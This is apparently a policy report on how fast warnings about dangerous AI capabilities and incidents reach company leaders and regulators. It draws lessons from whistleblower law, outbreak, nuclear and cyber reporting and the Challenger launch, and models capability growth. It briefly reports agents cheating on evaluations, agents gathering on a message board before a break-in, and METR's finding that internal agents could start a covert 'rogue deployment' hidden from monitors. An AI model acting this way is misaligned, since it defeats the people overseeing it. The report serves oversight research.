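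In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act and exchanging messages with officials. Legal protection against retaliation for such reports was due to start in August 2026. Under the EU's general whistleblower directive, an employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. An employee who hears nothing back must also report to a public authority before going public, or lose legal protection. The authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An employee who goes straight to the authority therefore waits about three months in an ordinary case before going public, and one who tries the employer first may wait a little over six. Employees don't have to wait if the danger to the public is imminent.

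The United States has no equivalent federal law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still in committee at the end of that year. As introduced, the bill would protect staff who report security lapses or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the company had broken no law. An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue if the department hadn't decided the case within 180 days. The bill sets no deadline for passing on the warnings that employees report.

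### How long a concern could take to reach a board

| Route | What the employee hears | When directors must hear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct report | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update by day 30 | No limit |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | Notice when the review ends | No limit |
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | No fixed time | "Regularly", for substantial cases |
| California's anonymous channel | Update every month | About 92 days if the company reports at even intervals |
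| EU directive, internal report | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback within 3 months after that | No limit |
| Message straight to a director | No fixed time | The same day, if the director reads it |

The 92-day wait applies when an employee reports a concern just after the directors' quarterly update. If concerns arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is about 46 days. The worst case could be longer, because "once each quarter" doesn't have to mean every three months. A company could update its directors on 1 January 2027 and next on 30 June, so a concern reported on 2 January would take 179 days to reach them.

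These are outer limits, and a sensible compliance officer would phone a director about an urgent danger. But a company can release a model before they run out. OpenAI released Astra to its first customers 27 days after it first concluded that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. An employee who used California's channel on the day OpenAI reached that conclusion might not have received even one monthly update by the release.

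Writing to a director, as Aschenbrenner did, is much faster than any of the formal routes. It is also risky for the employee, if his account of the consequences is right. Companies could remove most of that risk by naming a director who accepts safety concerns from any member of staff and reads them within a day or two.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

A reporting channel speeds up warnings only if people are willing to use it, and there is little good evidence on whether they are. OpenAI's policy doesn't include the number of reports the company receives, how long reviews take, or how many concerns reach the board.

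The closest thing to an audit is a document-based review from July 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven AI companies on 33 indicators. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders could therefore check little at the time, but whether a policy is published doesn't show whether staff know about it or trust it.

Open letters are a rough guide to what staff will say in public. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier, the 2026 call for slower development, while all four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously. OpenAI endorsed the 2026 letter, so signing it was much safer than criticising the company, though staff may also have become bolder in those two years.

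Staff could say in an anonymous survey whether they know where to take a safety concern, whether they have ever held one back and, if so, why. An auditor could also send test reports through each channel and measure how long they take to reach a director.

### How far to trust these accounts

Insiders can describe things that a company would never put in a published framework, such as the hallway conversation about India or the warning Aschenbrenner says he received. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the risks of superintelligent AI, but the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, according to a New Yorker finding reported by Tech Brew.

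However, these accounts come from a few people who chose to come forward. People who saw a warning reach decision-makers quickly have little reason to write an open letter about it, so the accounts can show that obstruction happens but not how often. Most of the specific accounts concern OpenAI, which could mean that OpenAI handles warnings worse than its competitors or that more of its former staff have spoken publicly.

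Many witnesses have also fallen out with the company they describe, and some were fired. This is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them, and companies also have reasons to give slanted accounts. Confidentiality makes checking harder, because the emails that would show when a warning was sent usually belong to the employer. Robinson could describe OpenAI's culture in a magazine, but publishing the date a particular test result reached Altman might have broken his confidentiality obligations.

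Subpoenas could get around some of this by compelling testimony from people who haven't volunteered it. Lawmakers could ask former staff for dates as well as opinions. California may also provide some numbers, because from 2027 its attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports AI employees make under SB 53.

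## Notification times in disease control, nuclear power and cybersecurity

Health officials have for years measured how long warnings about disease outbreaks take, and US nuclear plants have had reporting deadlines measured in hours since the 1980s. Many companies now have short deadlines for reporting cyberattacks too. Records from these fields give a rough idea of how quickly a warning can travel once people agree on what to report.

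### Disease outbreaks and the 7-1-7 target

In July 2021 Tom Frieden and colleagues at Resolve to Save Lives, a global health organisation, proposed the 7-1-7 target, which sets time limits for detecting, reporting and responding to an outbreak (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*). Health workers should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence and tell the public health authorities within 1 day of detecting it. Within 7 days of that report, responders should complete seven early actions, such as starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and setting up infection control. By May 2026 the organisation had supported the target's use in nearly 90 countries, according to McClelland (2026), one of its senior vice presidents.

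The 1-day limit is the closest match to escalation latency. It runs from the day anyone first records the event to the day an authority responsible for action hears of it.

*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events from 2018 to 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials in each country reconstructed the dates from existing records, then met for a day to agree on what had caused the delays. A later study in Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covered every event that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025.

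| Target | Five countries (41 events) | Thailand (1,435 events) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

In the five countries, the median event took six days to detect, but the authorities usually heard about it on the day it was detected. The slowest notification took 24 days, less than the 29 days OpenAI took to email the Australian government after documenting the Medicare breach.

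The gap between the two fields is probably smaller than this suggests. The five countries chose which events to study and assessed their own performance. The 7-1-7 clock for notification also starts only when somebody records the event. If a nurse sees a patient with early signs of Lassa fever and doesn't suspect the disease, the lost days count as detection time, but the weeks lost when OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board and didn't grasp what it meant counted as escalation latency. Low awareness among health workers was the most common cause of slow detection in the five countries, accounting for 12 of the 41 obstacles officials listed.

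Officials also listed 32 obstacles to notification. Seven were failures to tell the right authority, and four were technical problems such as poor network coverage. The largest group, 14, arose in district, state and other offices between the clinic and the national ministry. Clear reporting lines helped most often, followed by having a named person at the clinic who could report to the health system.

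People reported frightening diseases faster. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever in the five countries met all three limits, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. In Thailand, officials learned of 95 percent of dangerous diseases on time. None of the Thai events in hotels met the full target, perhaps partly because a hotel can lose guests by reporting an outbreak.

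The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries warn each other, also limit how long officials can spend deciding whether an event is serious. Under the text with its latest amendments, set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), national officials must be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours and must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, about three days in total. The AI reporting laws don't set a comparable limit on how long recognition can take, although New York's reasonable-belief test comes close.

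A country must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox or of a new subtype of human influenza, with almost no assessment. Officials assess other events, including clusters of severe illness with no known cause, using a standard decision procedure. If they lack the information to complete it, the amended text says they should still keep WHO informed. WHO generally doesn't share this early information with other countries until it declares an emergency, so a country risks less by sending an uncertain report.

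### How nuclear plants sort events by severity

US nuclear plants report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, and the deadline depends on the event. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* lists the events, and the table gives a few examples.

| Deadline | What the plant reports |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after declaring it | An emergency |
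| 1 hour | An authorised departure from the plant's technical specifications |
| 4 hours | A shutdown that the technical specifications require |
| 4 hours | A safety event for which the plant plans a news release |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to the plant's main safety barriers |
| 8 hours | A condition that nobody had analysed and that significantly reduces safety |

Each plant's approved emergency plan defines classes of emergency, the most serious being a "general emergency". The operator decides which class applies and declares it. The plant then calls state or local agencies and, immediately afterwards, the NRC. The one-hour limit starts at the declaration, so it doesn't cover the time the operator spends classifying the event, which is governed by separate rules on emergency plans. For the other events in the table, the limit starts when the event occurs. This is practical because control-room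 instruments register most of them immediately.

A nuclear plant doesn't have to explain an event before making the first call. After that, it must immediately report any worsening, the results of its checks, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The NRC can also ask it to keep a phone line open. An AI company could likewise report a strange test result before finding the cause, which may take weeks.

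The list has changed many times since 1983. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) removed or relaxed some requirements for events with little bearing on safety. AI regulators could likewise start with an imperfect list and cut it later.

### Early warnings after cyberattacks

NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that the European Union (2022) adopted for energy companies, hospitals and other important organisations, splits the report into stages:

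1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, the organisation sends an early warning. Where relevant, this says whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a notification with a first assessment of severity.
3. Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report.

The directive covers incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that already have, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ILR, a regulator in Luxembourg, tells organisations they can send the early warning before they know the impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. The authority should in turn reply within 24 hours where possible, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours.

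Evidence on whether deadlines speed up reporting comes mostly from other laws. Many US states give companies 30 to 60 days to tell people that their data has leaked. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies took, on average, the longest time the law allowed. This suggests that a shorter limit would bring faster notices, though some companies may have needed the time.

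The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator. SC Magazine's *Companies unable to meet stringent GDPR data breach reporting requirements* says that, in British records obtained by a security firm, companies took 60 days on average to detect a breach and another 21 to report it. Some of these breaches may predate the 72-hour limit, so the figures are weak evidence that companies ignored it. But detection took longer than notification, as it usually did in the AI incidents of 2026.

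Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock markets have had four business days to disclose a cyberattack that matters to investors. The four days start when the company decides that the attack is "material", as the law firm Debevoise (2024) explains. In the first year, companies disclosed attacks an average of about nine days after detecting them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is quick, but the average excludes companies that never decided an attack was material and so never filed.

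The quality of these reports was a bigger problem than their speed. Andy Lunsford, whose company sells incident-response software, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies weren't giving investors information they could use to make decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Take Conservative Approach to New SEC Rules* (2024) reports that many of the first companies to file did so before deciding whether the attack was material. SEC staff later encouraged companies to file such early notices under a separate, voluntary heading, and to file under the mandatory heading if they then found the attack to be material (Debevoise, 2025). Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* counted 41 companies that disclosed new incidents after April 2024, of which 26 used the voluntary heading.

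Short deadlines can also produce too many reports. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, an official at Britain's data regulator said it was getting 500 telephone reports a week and that about a third were unnecessary or fell short of the reporting threshold, according to IAPP's *Benchmarking for GDPR*. The law firm Pinsent Masons blamed unclear thresholds and fear of large fines. Those reports came from across the whole economy, whereas only a small number of companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could handle many false alarms from them.

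### The warning before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA that cold weather might stop the joint's rubber seals from working. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructed what happened to the warning.

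| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 January, about 2.30 pm | Thiokol's engineers meet to discuss the forecast |
| 5.15 pm | Thiokol's representative at the launch site phones a NASA manager |
| 8.45 pm | On a conference call, Thiokol advises against launching below 53°F |
| 10.30 pm | Thiokol's staff leave the call to confer |
| 11 pm | Thiokol's managers return and recommend launching |
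| 11.30 pm | NASA's booster managers phone the shuttle programme's manager about another matter and don't mention the seals |
| 28 January, 5 am | They tell the director of their NASA centre that the concern is resolved |
| 9.38 am | Planned launch time |

The warning reached NASA within three hours, more than 16 hours before the planned launch, and it reached people who could have stopped the countdown. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer on the call, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but would not recommend launching against it.

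The warning weakened because the people on the call reversed the burden of proof. Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly, but that night Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen soot that had leaked past the seals on an earlier cold launch, but he couldn't quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, although by Boisjoly's account no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

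The two NASA booster managers then treated the matter as settled. One of them, Stanley Reinartz, confirmed to the commission that he had decided not to raise it with the next level of management. Four more senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

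The way problems were classified had weakened earlier warnings too. The booster team didn't log damage to the seals as an "anomaly", so nobody wrote the reports that the programme's manager would have received after each flight. OpenAI's habit of treating misbehaving agents as a research question may have had a similar effect in 2026.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, disputes the view that poor communication was the main cause. It argues that the centre's managers had studied the booster joints for years, had reported their conclusions to their superiors, and sincerely believed the joints were safe. Two of the centre's engineers had called the design "completely unacceptable" in 1979, but successful test firings persuaded the managers that it was acceptable. On this account, faster reporting wouldn't have helped much, because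 the managers would have passed on their confidence along with the facts.

Either way, a record of notification times would have made the case look like a success. A committee can summarise an unresolved objection as a concern that staff have "addressed", so an AI company that times its warnings should also send the chief executive the evaluators' original words and record whether the evaluators still object.

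### Which practices would work for AI

Severity tiers suit AI incidents because many are as easy to recognise as a reactor shutdown. A company could require staff to tell the chief executive within an hour if an agent breaks into an outside system, and within eight hours if an agent reaches the internet from a sealed test. Staged notices would also work for AI, and the EU's AI code already uses them. The 24-hour warning under NIS2 requires so little information that a company could send one without knowing what its agent had done.

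Timing each stage would take little work, but only if companies record the right dates from the start. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) found that, of the US states it examined, only Maine had three years of records with discovery dates, so the paper couldn't separate slow detection from slow notification. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) separated them for California, using 2,123 notices collected by hand. AI regulators could avoid this work by asking on the reporting form when the event happened, when anyone first saw evidence of it, when staff understood it and when the chief executive heard about it.

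Capability findings are much harder to fit into such a system. Doctors around the world agree on what a case of smallpox is, and a laboratory can confirm it. AI companies use different tests and thresholds, so a score of 62 percent on one company's hacking test may mean little to another. A rule like the nuclear one for conditions that nobody has analysed could partly solve this problem. A company could report when it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra, without first agreeing with its competitors on how to prove that a model has it.

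The start date is also hard to determine. For a new disease, investigators can usually work back to the first patient's symptoms, but a model's abilities build up gradually. Health officials face a similar problem with diseases that are always present, so they count an outbreak from the day cases pass a level set in advance. AI companies could likewise rerun a test on copies of the model saved earlier in training and find the first one to pass the alert level. This would date the start of the detection delay, though the date would depend on where the company set that level.

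## How short the delay must be if capabilities grow quickly

Health officials aim to report an outbreak within a day of detecting it, and US nuclear plants must report an emergency within an hour of declaring it. The limit for AI warnings should depend on how much can change before a warning arrives.

### How much a model can improve during a delay

If a measure of AI ability doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during a delay of L days. It took about 12 weeks, or 84 days, for the Australian government to hear of the Medicare breach. With a doubling time of 120 days, the measure would grow by a factor of 2^(84/120), or about 1.6, over such a delay. With a doubling time of 30 days, it would grow by a factor of 2^(84/30), or about 7. In the second case, by the time anyone read the warning, the company would have a far stronger model than the one described in it.

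The formula leaves out a lot:

- A finished model mostly stays as it is. The growth comes from further training, better tools and the next model, so a delay costs much less if the company has stopped training.
- Many dangers have thresholds. Growth of 5 percent matters a great deal if it takes a model past the point where it can break into a power company, and growth of 60 percent may not matter if the model is still far from that point.
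- Abilities can jump, while the formula assumes smooth growth.
- A score isn't a danger. A model that can do software tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as harmful, and it may be no better at helping someone in a laboratory.

### How quickly abilities are doubling

The best-known measure with a published doubling time is METR's time horizon, which rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of 12 hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The agent usually finishes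 several times faster than the human.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar doubling time on a second benchmark, 4.8 months (about 146 days), though it relied on a language model's guesses of how long humans would take.

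Progress has probably sped up on other measures as well as on METR's tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

METR's measure has become less reliable as models have improved. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had no published figures for several newer models. Very long tasks are scarce, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that estimates of how long humans take to complete them are more often guesses. Agents also cheat, and on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs first scored as successes, according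 to Metavert. Each evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, which delays even its best figures.

Claude Mythos Preview may have been the kind of jump the formula misses. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* used the two models' scores on a broader index to estimate that Mythos Preview's horizon was about 87 hours, which is almost three doublings in two months, or one every three weeks. If this indirect estimate is right, a company that had planned around a doubling every four months would have badly underestimated progress that spring.

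The table applies the formula to two legal deadlines and the Medicare wait. The 65-day column assumes progress twice as fast as METR's fit, and the 30-day column is a much faster, hypothetical case. The last row gives the longest delay that keeps growth within 10 percent, an arbitrary limit.

| | Doubling every 210 days | Every 129 days | Every 65 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in 3 days (New York's deadline) | 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
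| Growth in 15 days (California's deadline) | 5% | 8% | 17% | 41% |
| Growth in 84 days (Medicare wait) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 7 times |
| Longest delay for 10% growth | 29 days | 18 days | 9 days | 4 days |

At the measured rate, a company that gets a warning to its chief executive and acts within two weeks loses little. The hypothetical company that paused 22 days after a dangerous capability appeared would be slightly too slow by the 10 percent standard. If capabilities doubled every month, a company would have to find, report and act on a danger within four days to meet the standard.

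### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Doubling times could shrink if AI takes over more of AI development. The most detailed public evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

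The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the argument.

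Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI had automated some parts of the work but that humans remained involved. On 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors.

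These two statements conflict less than they seem to. AI can speed up several stages of research without speeding up the whole process, if people still have to wait for experiments to finish. The October report also came out before most of the releases that Kavukcuoglu was discussing. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November, and notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own. But those four releases could be versions of one advance, and an interview about a successful product is weaker evidence than a technical assessment. The October finding is the better guide to Google's progress up to then, and it doesn't contradict METR's finding, which concerns a different company.

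Experts disagreed about where this leads even before METR's assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers expect full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already use.

### A warning about acceleration that took months

The evidence of faster growth at Anthropic was slow to reach the public. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the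 private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A company meets it when progress is, or seems likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

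The public therefore learned of this possibility 113 days after the date of the models. With a doubling time of 129 days, capabilities would have grown by a factor of about 1.8 in that time. Anthropic had told METR of its doubts well before then, so outside evaluators had a shorter wait. But the sentence it published left out this uncertainty, which readers needed to know about to judge how close the company was to its own threshold.

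### A scenario of much faster growth

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, set out what the finding would imply if it holds. Her argument, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains it, has four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by improvements in methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
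2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so AI has to help more and more just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's estimate for October 2026 is about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.
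4. Better models then speed up researchers further. If this acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

If researchers work ten times faster, as estimated, then during an eight-day delay in escalating a warning they would do work that previously took 80 days, while the safety committee would still meet at human speed.

The last step is the weakest. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive, and limited computing power for experiments could slow progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version. A benchmark index may also rise faster than a company's ability to do open-ended research.

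Even a milder kind of compounding would make existing delays much more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abilities now double in 120 days and that each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before. The first five doublings take 120, 90, 68, 51 and 38 days, or about a year, and the next takes 28 days. During an 84-day delay, abilities would grow by a factor of 1.6 at the start of the year and almost 8 at the end, even if the doublings stopped getting faster at that point. If a company set its reporting deadlines once a year, they could become useless before the next review.

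### A model of how late tests detect danger

Warnings can't start until a test picks up the danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this detection delay. It makes three main assumptions:

- Every danger sits on a single scale of severity, and each test looks for one level on that scale.
- Tests are more sensitive at some levels than at others.
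- The company judges a model by the most severe danger that any test has found. Tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm.

Suppose the threshold for concern is at level d and the model has reached a higher level, m. If the tests have the same sensitivity, k, at every level, the chance that they have detected the crossing is 1 − e^(−k(m − d)). This chance is zero at the threshold and rises as the model moves past it, because more of the tests can then detect the crossing. By the time the model is one level past the threshold, the company has an 86 percent chance of knowing if the sensitivity is 2, and a 39 percent chance if it is 0.5.

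Bova and colleagues then let danger rise by one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compared strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive.

| Tests | Average lag, strong tests | Average lag, weak tests | Chance that weak tests never detect the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Almost no testing above level 6 | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps | 40% |

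The second row's shorter lag for weak tests is misleading because the average covers only the crossings that the tests eventually detected. A company that looked only at the dangers it had detected could believe it had become faster while it was missing four times as many dangers.

Detection depends on which levels the tests target as well as on the tests' quality. When the company put almost all its effort into levels well above the threshold, the lag grew by about one step. When it set the threshold above the levels it tested well, it had more than an 80 percent chance of never noticing that the threshold had been crossed. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a testing budget between dangers close to what current models can do and more severe ones. They also warn that competition encourages companies to stop building harder tests, so that detection looks good for years and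 then suddenly gets much worse.

The lag is measured in steps of AI progress, so its length in days depends on how fast capabilities grow. If one step were one doubling, a lag of 1.5 steps would last about 194 days with a doubling time of 129 days, and 45 days with a doubling time of 30. Tests would catch the danger sooner under faster growth only if the company tested at every stage of that growth. A thorough evaluation still takes a week or two, and a committee still needs time to read it, however quickly models improve.

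Nobody has yet fitted the model to real tests. Bova and colleagues say they can't easily work out the sensitivity of existing evaluations, and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out false alarms. This is its most serious gap for a company deciding when to act, because false alarms are the main drawback of acting early. The model is useful for comparing testing strategies, but it can't predict how many days a particular company would take.

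### Weeks for growing abilities, minutes for agents

Even if abilities doubled every 30 days, they would grow by only about 0.1 percent in an hour. But an agent that is already capable enough can do serious damage in that hour. Before the Hugging Face break-in, dozens of OpenAI's agents gathered on a message board within hours.

Capability findings therefore need deadlines in days, and incidents involving active agents need deadlines in minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits a model that is breaking into a server, but not the question of whether a model could help a novice with a virus. An 18-day process might be fast enough to handle that question at the current rate of capability growth, but it would be far too slow for the break-in.

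A capability finding can require a response within hours. For example, a test may show that a model has become good at hiding its actions from monitors when thousands of copies of it are already at work inside the company. The company can then no longer assume that its monitors would raise an alert in time.

METR studied this risk in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents deployed there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers work from March to June, before the Hugging Face attack became public.

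### Why the release date is no longer enough

Release used to set a deadline. A company had to finish its tests, write its safety report and get approval by a fixed day, so the people preparing the launch had a reason to ask for any warning that was delayed. Internal deployment has no such deadline, because use can spread from a few researchers to a whole department and then to automated systems that run the model day and night, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

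The most capable models are the ones that companies haven't released. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Outsiders who wait for each release therefore see the growth late. AI's benefit to AI research comes from internal use anyway.

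Laws tied to release dates don't cover a model's internal use before release. California is an exception because it requires summaries of internal risk, but only every three months. If a company began using a dangerous model just after sending one summary, it could wait about 92 days before sending the next. In that time, the model's successors could become 1.6 times as capable at METR's measured rate of growth, or more than 8 times as capable if capabilities doubled every 30 days.

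Companies could instead use the first day of internal use as a checkpoint. But Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviour, so a company would need further checkpoints as more staff and agents use the model. For example, it could require a new review whenever the number of agents running the model grows tenfold, or before the model gets access to the systems that train its successor. Each review would slow down the company's own engineers, who have the most to gain from using a new model early.

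### Alerts below the threshold

A company that can't shorten its delay can start the process earlier. It can set an alert level by dividing the danger threshold by the growth it expects during the delay. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the company needs 22 days to get from a new ability to a pause. The company should set the alert at about 36 hours if the length of tasks the model can do doubles every 129 days, or about 24 hours if it doubles every 30 days.

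This works only with a metric that grows steadily and is reliable at the alert level. METR's tasks couldn't support an alert at 24 hours, because its figures are unreliable above 16. A model could also jump past the alert. If the estimate for Mythos Preview is right, Anthropic's models went from 12 hours to 87 in one generation, which would have skipped both alert levels and the threshold.

Some companies already use lower levels. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "tracked" as well as "critical" capability levels, and Anthropic has its early-warning threshold for AI research. But with a wide margin, a company has to pay for safeguards, or hold back a useful model, months before the model can do what the company fears. And as Anthropic's case shows, a margin helps little if people can still argue for months over whether a model has reached the lower level.

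### Tests tied to growth

Testing at fixed intervals puts an upper limit on detection delay if the tests can detect the danger. With a test every 30 days, a new ability is first tested within 30 days, and after 15 days on average. But a fixed interval allows more growth as doubling times shrink. The six-month interval that Anthropic adopted in 2024 would allow growth of about 2.7 times at METR's measured rate, and almost 70 times with a doubling time of 30 days.

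A company could instead test every time it expects abilities to have grown by 25 percent. That means testing about every six weeks at the measured rate, or every ten days if abilities double every 30 days. A full METR evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, so in the faster case each test would be due before the previous one had finished.

The practical answer is to run quick automated tests on every saved version of a model and reserve thorough tests for versions that score unusually well. Quick tests miss more and raise more false alarms, and someone has to read the results. Frequent testing also takes up specialists who could be building harder tests, which Bova and colleagues' model suggests would be a better use of their time.

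### Pauses authorised in advance

Executives can decide before a test which result will lead to a pause, and let the evaluators order the pause. In the invented case of the 62 percent score, the evaluator could have paused training when she read the result, 11 days before the chief executive did. She and her team could then have spent the same four days checking whether the result was real.

Immediate pauses lose training time to false alarms. Suppose that in one year the company tests 100 harmless versions of its models and 2 dangerous ones, and the tests flag both dangerous versions. Immediate pauses shorten exposure by 11 days for each dangerous version, or 22 days in all. Each false alarm stops training for four days.

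| Harmless versions that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are real | Training days lost to false alarms | Days lost for each day of exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1 in 6 | 40 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1 in 16 | 120 | 5.5 |

If the false alarm rate is 10 percent, the policy is worthwhile when training a dangerous model without protection for a day does more than 1.8 times as much harm as losing a day of training. This is easy to argue for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and harder for one that might be slightly better at phishing. At 30 percent, the company would lose a third of the year, and executives would almost certainly take the power away from the evaluators.

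When capabilities grow faster, each day of exposure involves a more capable model, but each lost day also puts the company further behind competitors that didn't stop. Checking alarms in one day instead of four would cut the losses in the table by three quarters. The company could also pause only the riskiest work, as OpenAI did with Astra.

### Automatic shutdown

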